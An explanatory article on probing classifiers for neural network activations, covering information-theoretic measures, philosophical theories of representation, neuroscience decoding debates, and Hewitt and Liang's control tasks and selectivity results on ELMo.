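# Probe selectivity and control tasks: telling what a neural network's activations contain from what a probe can learn

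## Probes, activations and bits: the terms needed

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network carries in its internal states. A researcher takes a trained network and records the numbers it computes partway through processing each input. The researcher then trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a photograph has a lion in it. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, researchers usually conclude that the network has encoded the property.

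That conclusion can be wrong, because the probe is itself a learner. A high score may mean that the recorded numbers hold the property in readable form, or only that the probe, given enough labelled examples, learned to compute the property from whatever information they contained. Since about 2018, researchers have devised controls to distinguish these cases. Understanding the controls requires knowing what a probe is and what its score measures.

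### Training a probe

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. This new list is called the layer's activation vector, or its "activations" or "representation". Each layer produces one such vector per input or, in a language model, one per token (a word or piece of a word). We write $h$ for this vector and $d$ for the number of entries in it. In language models, $d$ ranges from hundreds to many thousands, and a single entry may not mean anything on its own.

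In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) describes two models, each with its own dataset. The original model maps inputs to the outputs it was trained to produce; his example is a network that labels texts by sentiment. The probe maps that network's activations at one layer to a different property, such as part of speech. To train the probe, the researcher freezes the original model so that its weights no longer change, runs labelled inputs through it, and stores the activations with their labels. She then fits the probe to predict the labels from the activations. The probe's score is its accuracy on labelled data held out from the fitting.

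The simplest probe in common use is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each label. Multiplying $W$ by $h$ gives each label a weighted sum of the activations. Adding $b$ shifts these sums, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to put as much probability as possible on the correct labels.

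An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer in between. With a single one the formula is

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. That small bend in the middle matters a good deal. Suppose the label is "yes" exactly when two entries of $h$ have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two entries separates the yeses from the noes, so a linear probe fails, while an MLP probe with a handful of hidden units gets it right. The MLP probe is also far bigger. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used probes that chose among 45 part-of-speech tags, with 1,000 hidden units as the default for the MLP. For an activation vector of 1,000 entries, the linear probe would have about 45,000 weights and the MLP probe more than a million.

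Researchers have disagreed from early on about whether to use linear or MLP probes. Those who favour linear probes want to find information that is easy to access. Hewitt and Liang report the counterargument that a network may well encode useful properties non-linearly, and a linear probe would miss them. Current advice leans towards simpler probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends using the least expressive probe that works, and being cautious when an MLP probe succeeds after a linear one has failed.

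### Measuring in bits

Belinkov asks his readers whether a probe score of 87.8% is high. The answer depends on how well one could have guessed the label without the activations. Information theory supplies a scale on which zero means that the activations carry no information about the label. The theory's basic quantities come from Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. For a label $Y$ that takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$,

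$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. A label that never varies has an entropy of zero. A yes/no label reaches its maximum, 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once some other variable $X$ is known:

$$H(Y\mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

Here $X$ might be the activations, or just the answer that a probe gives. Knowing $X$ can never raise the average uncertainty about $Y$, and it leaves it unchanged only if the two are independent. The drop from one quantity to the other is the mutual information:

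$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Take a balanced yes/no label and a readout that is right 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Before the readout there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards one answer has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so the readout carries about 0.53 bits. Accuracy and information do not move in step: at 75%, halfway between guessing and perfection, the same sum gives only 0.19 bits. Now make the label rare, so that "yes" is correct for one example in ten. A readout that answers "no" every time is again right in 90% of cases, and it carries nothing at all. The same accuracy stands for half a bit in one case and zero in the other.

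Cross-entropy is the quantity that most probes minimise in training. It measures how badly a set of predicted probabilities $q$ fits the true ones $p$:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for predicting with the wrong probabilities, and it is never negative. In practice, one computes a probe's cross-entropy by averaging $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label over the held-out examples. If the probe in the balanced case gives its answer a probability of 0.9 each time, its cross-entropy is the 0.47 bits found above. An overconfident probe that makes the same choices but gives each a probability of 0.99 has the same accuracy but a cross-entropy of about 0.68 bits, and the extra 0.21 bits are the penalty for its overconfidence.

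This is why researchers can use a probe to estimate mutual information. Averaged over the activations, a probe's cross-entropy is the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ plus a penalty for how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Subtracting the cross-entropy from $H(Y)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information (ignoring sampling error from a finite test set), and a better probe gives a higher bound. All of these quantities depend only on probabilities, not on what the label means.

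### Two explanations for a high score

Belinkov traces the method to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language systems of the time assigned to words. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation network. That October, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) extended the method to vision models. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers taking readings at many points in a network at once, and they prevented any training signal from flowing back from the probes into the network.

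One network Alain and Bengio measured, ResNet-50, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A linear probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell after almost every later block, reaching 31% after the sixteenth and last. Part of this fall comes from the measurement itself. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel to a single number, so the probe on the raw image had three numbers to work from and the last probe had 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over the six blocks with 1,024 channels, where the probes were all the same size, so probe size cannot explain that decrease.

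Linear probes can become more accurate with depth even though later layers hold no more information about the category than the raw pixels do. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, and by a theorem called the data processing inequality, such a step can lose information about a label but never add any. Alain and Bengio explain the improvement by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but only the picture would let a person quickly recognize the lion. On their account, the network rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use, and a linear probe measures how far this rearrangement has progressed.

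Such a probe works as a measuring instrument because it is weak. If it has enough hidden units and training data, it can do the rearranging itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that as long as the activations preserve the input without loss, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Hewitt's companion post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, gives the example of a large neural network trained on a camera's image files to label what is in them. The set-up is the same as in probing, with the camera as the original model, the files as its activations and the classifier as the probe, yet nobody would say that the camera had learned to classify images. High accuracy here mainly shows what the classifier learned. It shows only that the camera kept the information the classifier needed.

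The "without loss" was an assumption in 2019, but it has since been proved, at least for the transformer networks that underlie current language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different input texts lead to different activations, both before training, when the weights are random, and throughout training. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two inputs that produced the same activations, and their algorithm, SIPIT, recovered the exact input text from the activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the theorem holds "almost surely", meaning that exceptions have probability zero when the starting weights are drawn at random, and that it treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers store them with finite precision.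 *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that the older model GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions, and says the remaining difficulty is computing the input efficiently.

Taken at face value, the theorem implies that if the activations determine the text, then any label determined by the text has zero conditional entropy given the activations. The same is true for an untrained network. Since the information is always present, a probing score is only of interest as a measure of how easily a probe can extract it.

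A probe's capacity is the range of labellings it can learn, whatever the activations were trained to encode. Capacity grows with the number of weights, and it also depends on how much training data the probe gets and how strongly the researcher constrains it during fitting. Even a linear probe, given $d$ activations, can fit any yes/no labelling of $d+1$ training examples, provided the examples do not line up in some special way. Alain and Bengio faced this problem with another vision network, Inception v3, whose first layers produce a few million numbers per image. A single probe on such a layer would have taken up gigabytes. They also worried that it might fit noise, making its results meaningless, so they gave each probe a random 1,000 of the numbers instead.

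Scoring a probe on held-out data catches one that has only memorised its training examples, since that doesn't help it on new ones. It doesn't catch a probe that has memorised something that recurs in the new examples, as words often do. Hewitt and Liang measured this kind of rote learning with control tasks, in which every word gets a random label and keeps it throughout. For this reason, *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares a probe to a craftsperson rather than a thermometer, because its results depend on skill as well as materials. The post also explains that a good score supports only the narrow claim that the activations have features from which one family of probes, trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can predict the property on held-out examples better than from some baseline set of activations.

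Even a claim that passes all these tests describes only the activations and the probe, not the network's behaviour. A property is decodable if some probe can predict it from the activations. It is used if the network's output depends on that information. A probe cannot establish that a property is used, because activations may contain what Barez and colleagues describe as leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses.

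## What Shannon information measures and why it leaves out meaning

Claude Shannon left meaning out of information theory on purpose. He wanted to reproduce at one end of a line a message chosen at the other. Messages often have a meaning, Shannon wrote on the first page of his 1948 paper, but "these semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Engineers don't know in advance which message a customer will send, so their equipment must handle every possible one. They only need to know how many possible messages there are and how probable each one is. A teletype machine with 32 symbols, any of which may follow any other, can send five bits per symbol, whatever the messages mean.

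Shannon also generated text from probabilities alone, choosing each word according to how often it follows the previous word in English. One stretch read "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable as English. Nobody meant anything by the text, but the process that produced it still has an entropy, and an engineer could use that to work out how much capacity a line would need to carry it.

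### What the formula ignores

Written out in full, the mutual information between a label $Y$ and a set of activations $X$ is

$$I(Y;X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The right side contains only probabilities. The values $x$ and $y$ just distinguish the cases, so changing the labels "true" and "false" to any other distinct names, such as "purple" and "green", leaves every term in the sum the same. Even swapping the two labels doesn't change the total. A readout that is always right about a balanced yes/no label carries 1 bit, and so does one that is always wrong, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can reverse its answers. The sum measures how reliably a signal varies with the label, but not whether the signal is true or false.

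Nemenman (2011) points out in *Information theory and adaptation* that the mutual information between two variables stays the same when either is reversibly re-encoded, whereas differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables, can change. For example, doubling each of $d$ activations adds $d$ bits to their differential entropy but doesn't change their mutual information with the label. This is convenient because mutual information doesn't depend on the units of measurement. But a reversible code could also scramble the activations so thoroughly that no practical probe would learn anything from them, and the mutual information would still be the same.

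### True sentences and sentences about cities

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half false. By accident, every true sentence mentions a city and no false one does. She runs the sentences through a language model and looks for information about truth in its activations. The labels "true" and "mentions a city" apply to the same 500 sentences, so both have the same joint distribution with the activations, and therefore the same mutual information, at every layer of every network.

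Suppose she finds a yes/no signal in the activations, perhaps whether some weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold, and it matches the label 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Like the 90% readout in the previous section, the signal carries about 0.53 bits about truth, and it carries the same amount about cities. She can't determine which of the two it follows through any statistical analysis of these activations and labels.

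Measuring the signal on new sentences will help. Suppose the signal actually depends on whether a sentence mentions a city. It is "yes" for 90% of the sentences that mention one and 10% of the rest, whether or not they are true. The table shows what she would measure in three datasets, each with equal numbers of true and false sentences.

| True sentences that mention a city | False sentences that mention a city | Bits about "mentions a city" | Bits about "true" |
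|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.53 | 0 |

In the middle row, the signal is "yes" for $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$ of the true sentences and for 26% of the false ones, so a researcher who had only this dataset could report a truth signal with 74% accuracy. In the bottom row, the accuracy is no better than chance, although the network is the same in all three rows. If the signal had followed truth instead, the last two columns would be swapped.

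Probes trained to detect true statements face this problem in practice. Breaking the correlation between two labels can rule one of them out, as the bottom row does for truth, but it doesn't prove that the signal is about the other. Sentences that mention a city probably also contain more capital letters and discuss geography more often, and the researcher would have to separate each of these from the mention of a city.

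### Theories that add meaning

The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed a theory of semantic information in the early 1950s. They began with a simple formal language and listed every state of the world that it can describe. The content of a statement is the set of states that it rules out. The amount of information depends on the states it leaves open:

$$\mathrm{inf}(s) = -\log_2 m(s)$$

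where $m(s)$ is the combined logical probability of those states. Take a language with three independent yes/no facts, A, B and C, which allow eight states, and give each state the same probability. "A holds" leaves four states open and has 1 bit of information. "A and B hold" leaves two open and has 2 bits. "C holds" also has 1 bit, the same as "A holds", but it rules out different states, so the two statements have different contents.

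On this theory, "the sentence is true" and "the sentence mentions a city" differ in content even if they coincide in the researcher's dataset, because they rule out different possibilities, including sentences she never collected. However, Bar-Hillel and Carnap could calculate content only because they already knew what each statement meant, and researchers don't start with that knowledge about activations. The theory also doesn't distinguish true information from false. A false statement has as much content as an equally probable true one, and a contradiction has the most because it rules out every state.

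In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Fred Dretske instead defined information by what a signal allows someone to know. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is true only if the signal makes it certain, meaning that its probability is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. The connection must also be lawful, not a coincidence. In the city example, all the true sentences happen to mention a city, but no law makes them do so, so a signal that depends on whether a sentence mentions a city doesn't carry the information that the sentence is true.

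Dretske's requirement of certainty is so strict that the researcher's 90% signal carries no information, in his sense, about cities or about truth. His definition also rules out error, because a signal cannot carry the information that a sentence mentions a city if the sentence doesn't. But maps, gauges and beliefs can be wrong, so a theory of representation has to allow for error. Dretske later tried to allow for it by basing what a state represents on what it has the function of indicating.

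Other philosophers have also relied on functions. Some, such as Ruth Millikan, emphasise the consumer of a signal, meaning whatever responds to it, while Karen Neander emphasises the mechanism that produces it. *What kind of information is brain information?* (Rathkopf, *Topoi*, 2017) gives an example from biology. Some bacteria release a molecule when they detect many others of their kind nearby, and neighbours that receive it may join in forming a biofilm, a layer that can keep the colony attached to a surface where there is food. This response serves the bacteria's evolutionary interests, which justifies treating the molecule as a signal with a meaning. It also makes error possible. If a bacterium released the molecule when few others were nearby, those few would respond as if there were many.

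Nemenman likewise concludes that nobody can measure how well a device processes information without saying what it is for. His example is *E. coli*, a bacterium that swims towards nutrients. A biologist can measure how many bits its internal proteins carry about the surrounding nutrient concentration, but the cell may need only information about how much food it could take in. Nemenman discusses a remedy within Shannon's mathematics, which is to count only the bits that help to predict the future. Any action takes time, so those are the bits an organism can act on. He acknowledged in 2011 that experiments had not yet shown whether organisms optimise this quantity. Either way, counting predictive bits would separate useful bits from useless ones without settling what the useful ones are about, because if cities and truth always went together, a signal that helped to predict one would help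 equally to predict the other.

### Harding's criteria for language models

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding turns some of these ideas into tests for language models. She uses three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. A network's activations represent a property if all three hold: the activations carry information about the property (Information), the network uses that information to perform its task (Use), and the activations can represent the property incorrectly (Misrepresentation).

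The Information criterion requires only that a probe succeed, meaning that its cross-entropy on held-out inputs falls below some threshold. This is a weak test by itself, because a flexible enough probe with enough data could pass it for almost any property of the text. Whether a property meets all three criteria therefore depends mostly on the other two.

To test Use, the researcher changes the activations partway through the network's computation. Ideally, she would remove the information about the property that the later layers extract, but she doesn't know how they extract it. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and suggests restricting them to plausible ones, such as linear probes no larger than necessary. The researcher alters the activation vector so that all of these probes predict the property with less certainty, while the predictions of probes for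 other properties barely change. She then runs the rest of the network and checks whether its output gets worse.

The model's predictions also have to get worse in a way that matches the information removed. Suppose a model is given "the man with the children" and assigns a probability of 99% to "is" as the next word and 1% to "are". If removing information about singular and plural leaves the two at 50% each, this is evidence that the model was using that information. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", it may be doing its task worse, but its predictions still favor a singular verb, and the change has probably damaged something else.

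The test for Misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, has wrongly classified "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. To check, the researcher would push the probes' predictions towards "noun", again without disturbing other properties. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the explanation holds up. Under this test, an activation vector misrepresents a word if correcting the vector improves the network's performance, which gives a distinction between right and wrong that Shannon's formula lacks.

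The original 1,000 sentences in the city example cannot meet the requirement to leave other properties alone. Every probe for truth on them is equally a probe for cities, so nobody could weaken one probe while preserving the other. The researcher would need sentences in which truth and city vary separately, which Harding also recommends for correlated properties.

Harding describes the procedure as an ideal that real experiments can only approximate. Nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property, and any change to the activations will disturb some of those properties. One safeguard is to compare the intervention with random changes of the same size. Harding offers her criteria only as building blocks for a theory of representation, relative to a task that the researcher specifies. She deliberately avoids the question of whether a language model's internal states mean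 anything independently of human interpretation. Someone who doubts that they do could still accept all three tests as a guide to useful explanations.

### The decoding debate in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a parallel debate about brains. An experimenter shows an animal stimuli, records the activity of its neurons, and trains a decoder (in effect, a probe) to identify the stimulus from the recordings. If the decoder succeeds, this shows that the recordings contain information about the stimulus. It is less clear whether it shows that the brain represents the stimulus, because only the experimenter has a list of the stimuli to check the recordings against.

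Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that when neuroscientists say a neuron encodes some feature of an experiment, the code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's activity doesn't carry. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to the contrast of a picture as well as to the angle of the lines in it. An experimenter who keeps the contrast fixed can decode the angle from a neuron's firing rate, but the rest of the brain can't rely on the contrast being fixed. In *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, Brette adds that if neural activity informed the brain about the world in Shannon's sense, something would have to interpret the activity and relate it to the world. This is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "Cartesian theater", an inner screen with a spectator in front of it.

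Both arguments have replies. Experiments have found that a population of visual neurons can indicate the angle regardless of contrast, even though its individual neurons cannot, so in this case a reader of the whole population wouldn't need to know the contrast. Consumer theories don't require a spectator. The bacteria that form a biofilm, for example, act on the signal without ever translating it into a description of their surroundings.

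In a *Topoi* article, Rathkopf defends the use of Shannon information in neuroscience, arguing that it has more to do with meaning than people usually assume. Neuroscientists have estimated, for example, that an auditory neuron in a frog transmits 133 bits per second, and that 90% of the variability in its spikes (the electrical pulses neurons send) carries information about sounds. Rathkopf argues that if Shannon information were only correlation, such figures would describe no particular ability, because correlations are everywhere in the brain. But researchers treat these figures as measures of performance. To estimate them accurately, researchers have to choose stimuli of the kind the neuron evolved to handle, which requires some idea of its function.

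The amount of information also depends on the receiver. Rathkopf describes a picture file with a message hidden in it. The file may contain 2 Mb for the modem that downloads it, but only one bit for a terrorist waiting to learn whether to attack or hold off. He concludes that a neuron transmits Shannon information, in the sense that matters to neuroscience, only as part of a larger system that processes meaning. Individual neurons need not have meanings, since most of them contribute too little to an animal's behaviour for anyone to say what their spikes are about. In *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, Rathkopf also argues that these amounts of information are "relativistic", unlike the kinds of information that philosophers usually discuss.

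This is compatible with what Shannon wrote, because the formula still contains only probabilities. Meaning and function come in earlier, when researchers choose which variables to measure and which stimuli or sentences to use.

That decision can be difficult. In their 2026 article *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues report that estimates of how much of a neuron's activity is devoted to the stimulus are higher for natural sounds than for unnatural ones, which fits Rathkopf's view. But they add that unnatural stimuli are often more revealing, because many features occur together in nature. In their example, which is similar to the one about cities, the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, so a neural response to colour will look like a representation of ripeness. To distinguish the two, the experimenter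 needs a variety of apple that can be green when ripe.

Pohl and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence that a neural response represents a feature. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains. A response is invariant to another feature if it doesn't vary with that feature once the feature of interest is fixed. A response is functional if later processes use it. The first three have formulas, in which $s$ is the feature of interest, $n$ is the other feature and $r$ is the response. Conditional sensitivity, a variant of sensitivity, measures what the response reveals about $s$ when $n$ is already known.

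All of these formulas apply to the signal that tracks whether a sentence mentions a city. In the table below, $s$ is whether the sentence is true, $n$ is whether it mentions a city, and $r$ is the signal. In the "crossed" set, half of the true sentences and half of the false sentences mention a city.

| Measure | Formula | Original sentences | Crossed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to truth | $I(s;r)/H(s)$ | 0.53 | 0 |
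| Specificity to truth | $I(s;r)/H(r)$ | 0.53 | 0 |
| Invariance to cities | $1 - I(n;r\mid s)/H(r\mid s)$ | 1 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity to truth, given cities | $I(s;r\mid n)/H(s\mid n)$ | undefined (0/0) | 0 |

The invariance of 1 is misleading. Every true sentence in the original dataset mentions a city, so the researcher never sees how the signal responds to a true sentence without one. The signal therefore appears to ignore cities completely, although it responds to nothing else. Conditional sensitivity gives a better warning because it cannot be calculated until the dataset separates the two labels.

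A decoder or a probe estimates only sensitivity. Estimating specificity requires a model that predicts the response from the feature. A whole activation vector in a language model must have tiny specificity to any yes/no property, because the vector determines the entire input text. That text may take hundreds of bits to specify, and the property accounts for at most one of them.

Research on how the brain represents number shows how hard invariance can be to establish. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to how many items an animal or a person sees, and researchers have designed sets of images in which number, item size and spacing vary as independently as possible. Many results suggest that the neurons respond to number itself. But one brain-imaging study found that the number an area responded to most strongly depended on item size, and another found that overlapping areas responded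 to the size of written numerals. Pohl and colleagues consider the question open. One possibility they mention is that the neurons usually represent a mixture of quantities and represent number specifically only when the task requires it.

Whether a system uses the information in its neurons is a causal question, so the best evidence comes from intervention. In 1990, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons in a motion-sensitive visual area of monkeys' brains, and the monkeys' reports of which way things were moving shifted towards the direction those neurons respond to most strongly. Results like this make the objection that only the experimenter can read the neurons much weaker, though it is still a fair objection to claims based on decoding alone.

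Pohl and colleagues also explain why neuroscientists disagree about how powerful a decoder should be. Some use a decoder to estimate how much information the recordings contain. A deep neural network suits this purpose, provided that it doesn't overfit, because a decoder that is too simple will underestimate the amount. Others use a decoder to model how the brain itself reads the signal. They often use linear decoders because they assume that a single neuron or layer further along could read whatever a linear decoder can. The choice matters in the visual system, where a sophisticated decoder can already identify an object's category from the early areas, but the activity doesn't become highly specific to the category, or stop varying with details such as the object's orientation, until a later area, the inferotemporal cortex.

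## Part-of-speech tags in ELMo: the first control tasks

Researchers also disagreed about linear and MLP probes, but they had no systematic way to measure what a probe could learn by itself until Hewitt and Liang proposed one in 2019. They trained each kind of probe twice, once on a real linguistic task and once on an artificial task that the network could not have learned, and compared the two scores.

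They tested the idea on ELMo ("Embeddings from Language Models"), a language model. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained it to predict each word of a text from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. ELMo first computes a vector from each word's spelling, so the vector is the same wherever the word appears. Two recurrent layers then add context. A recurrent layer processes a sentence one word at a time, carrying information from each word to the next. Each of ELMo's layers does this in both directions and produces 1,024 numbers per word, 512 from each direction.

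Peters and colleagues also probed their own model. They trained a linear classifier to predict parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which annotators have labelled every word. Its 45 tags are finer than the parts of speech taught in school and distinguish, for example, singular nouns from plural ones. The classifier was right 97.3% of the time on the first recurrent layer and 96.8% on the second. The second layer did better on identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. Peters and colleagues concluded that the first layer represents syntax better and the second represents meaning better. They considered the tagging result a direct test of ELMo's activations, because a linear classifier "adds only a small amount of model capacity". Hewitt and Liang's experiments gave reasons to doubt both claims.

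### Building the control task

The control task for parts of speech uses the same sentences, the same activations and the same 45 tags as the real task. Only the assignment of tags to words is different. For every word type $v$ in the vocabulary, the researcher draws one tag at random and calls it $C(v)$. She then goes through the text and gives each word token the tag she drew for its type, whatever the rest of the sentence contains:

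$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the words of the sentence. Finally, she trains a new probe of the same design on these labels and scores it on held-out sentences labelled by the same rule. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their frequency in the real text, so each tag is about as common in the control task as in the real one, and guessing the most common tag works about equally well in both.

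Imagine a language with only three words: "the", "dogs" and "run". Suppose the researcher happens to draw "adverb" for "the", "preposition" for "dogs" and "adverb" again for "run". Two sentences would then have these labels:

| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| the dogs run | determiner, plural noun, verb | adverb, preposition, adverb |
| dogs run the run | plural noun, verb, determiner, singular noun | preposition, adverb, adverb, adverb |

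The real tag of "run" depends on the sentence, since the word can be a verb or a noun (as in "a ski run"), but its control tag is always "adverb". It doesn't matter that "the" and "run" have the same control tag, which is bound to happen often with thousands of words and only 45 tags.

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have two properties, which they call randomness and structure. Randomness means that the researcher draws each word's tag independently, without regard to grammar. Even with three words there are $45^3 = 91{,}125$ possible assignments, and ELMo's training contained no information about which one a researcher would later draw. The activations therefore can't contain the control labels as they might contain real parts of speech, but they can contain each word's identity. To get a control label right, the probe has to identify "dogs" from its activation vector and then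 produce the tag it memorised for "dogs" during training. This tag doesn't help the probe label "run", nor would it help with "cats" in a larger vocabulary.

Structure means that a word keeps the same tag throughout the text, which gives the probe something to learn. Hewitt and Liang contrast this with experiments from 2017 in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave networks labels chosen at random for each example. Every probe would score at chance on held-out examples with such labels, however well it memorises words.

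Because the probe has to learn each word's tag from examples, it can only guess at words that never appeared in its training data. This sets a ceiling on control accuracy. If a fraction $c$ of the held-out tokens belong to word types that the probe met in training, and guessing is right with probability $g$, the ceiling is

$$c + (1-c)\,g$$

With 96% of the tokens familiar and guesses right one time in ten, for instance, no probe could be expected to score above 96.4%.

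Real tags, unlike random ones, follow rules that carry over to new words. For example, a capital letter helps to identify an unfamiliar word as a name. Toutanova and Manning built a conventional tagger that correctly labelled 96.86% of words in the Penn Treebank, and 86.91% of the words it had not seen before.

The ability to memorise words matters because a probe can also use it on the real task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* calls this the "probe confounder problem". Suppose that, in the three-word language, the network's activations clearly separate nouns from everything else and also reveal which word is which, but contain nothing else that distinguishes determiners from verbs. A probe that could read only the noun signal would confuse "the" with the verb "run". A probe that can also recognise words will memorise that "the" is a determiner, and that "run" is a verb whenever the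 noun signal is absent. It will get every tag right, and the researcher may credit the network with a distinction that the probe learned from the labels.

### Selectivity on part-of-speech tags

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang wanted probes that score high on the real task and low on the control task. Low control accuracy is not enough on its own, because a probe that performs badly at everything also has it.

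Their main experiments used the activations of ELMo's first recurrent layer and a training set of 39,832 sentences. The scores, in per cent, are for probes with default settings on held-out sentences:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, where an MLP beats the linear probe by only a tenth of a point. But adding one hidden layer to the linear probe raises control accuracy by 21.6 points. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that the MLP's slight advantage on real tags may come from its greater capacity rather than from extracting more information from ELMo.

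The linear probe also memorised a lot for a classifier that supposedly adds little capacity. It learned arbitrary tags for enough words to label 71.2% of the text correctly. Accuracy is measured over tokens, so a correct tag for "the" counts every time the word appears, and learning the tags of the most common words is enough to label much of the text correctly.

Low selectivity makes the probe's accuracy weaker evidence about ELMo, because it shows that the probe could have tagged real text largely by memorising words. It doesn't prove that the probe did so. Researchers soon disagreed about whether memorising should count against a probe at all.

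Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLP probes with one hidden layer, and compared the tags that each group confused, to find out whether selective and unselective probes make different mistakes. The MLPs improved most over the linear probes in distinguishing adjectives from nouns within phrases. In "rental equipment", for example, the Treebank tags "rental" as an adjective, but the linear probes labeled it a noun. The distinction is subtle because English nouns can also modify other nouns.

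The linear probes were much better than the MLPs at recognising singular proper nouns. The MLPs often labelled a name as plural when it ended in "s", as in "Environmental Systems Co.", "Cara Operations Co." and "Dataproducts". Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that ELMo's activations contain separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, and that the MLP is expressive enough to pick up both independently and combine them, which a linear probe is less able to do. They offer this as a guess based on reading through examples. If they are right, the MLP was constructing a category from separate clues, and its answers are weaker evidence of how ELMo itself classifies words. The MLP may also have combined separate clues to distinguish adjectives from nouns, so the same doubt could apply to its successes.

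### Attaching words to their heads

In the second task, which concerns sentence structure, the probe picks out the position of each word's head. A word's head is the word it attaches to in a dependency analysis, and every word in a sentence except the root has one. In one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday," the word "Committee" attaches to "hold", and "a" attaches to "hearing". Hewitt and Liang scored each attachment separately, without requiring that the answers form a tree, and left out the root.

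The control task could not assign each word a fixed position, because sentences differ in length and a six-word sentence has no ninth word. Instead, each word type was randomly assigned, with equal probability, one of three rules that work in any sentence: attach the word to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. In the example, the control task attaches "Committee" to itself, "Means" to the first word, and "hearing" to the full stop, which counts as the last word. "The" and "the" follow different rules because the capital letter makes them separate word types.

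Finding a head requires a comparison between two words, so the simplest probe for this task is bilinear. It gives each candidate head $j$ of word $i$ the score

$$h_j^{\top} A\, h_i + b$$

and a softmax then runs over all positions in the sentence. The matrix $A$ and the number $b$ are what the probe learns. The MLP probes take the two activation vectors joined end to end and pass them through one or two hidden layers. With default settings, the results on ELMo's first layer were:

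| Probe | Real heads | Control heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(In the text of their paper, Hewitt and Liang give 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe. That figure belongs to a version with dropout, a restriction described below. The 6.6 in their table agrees with the two accuracies.)

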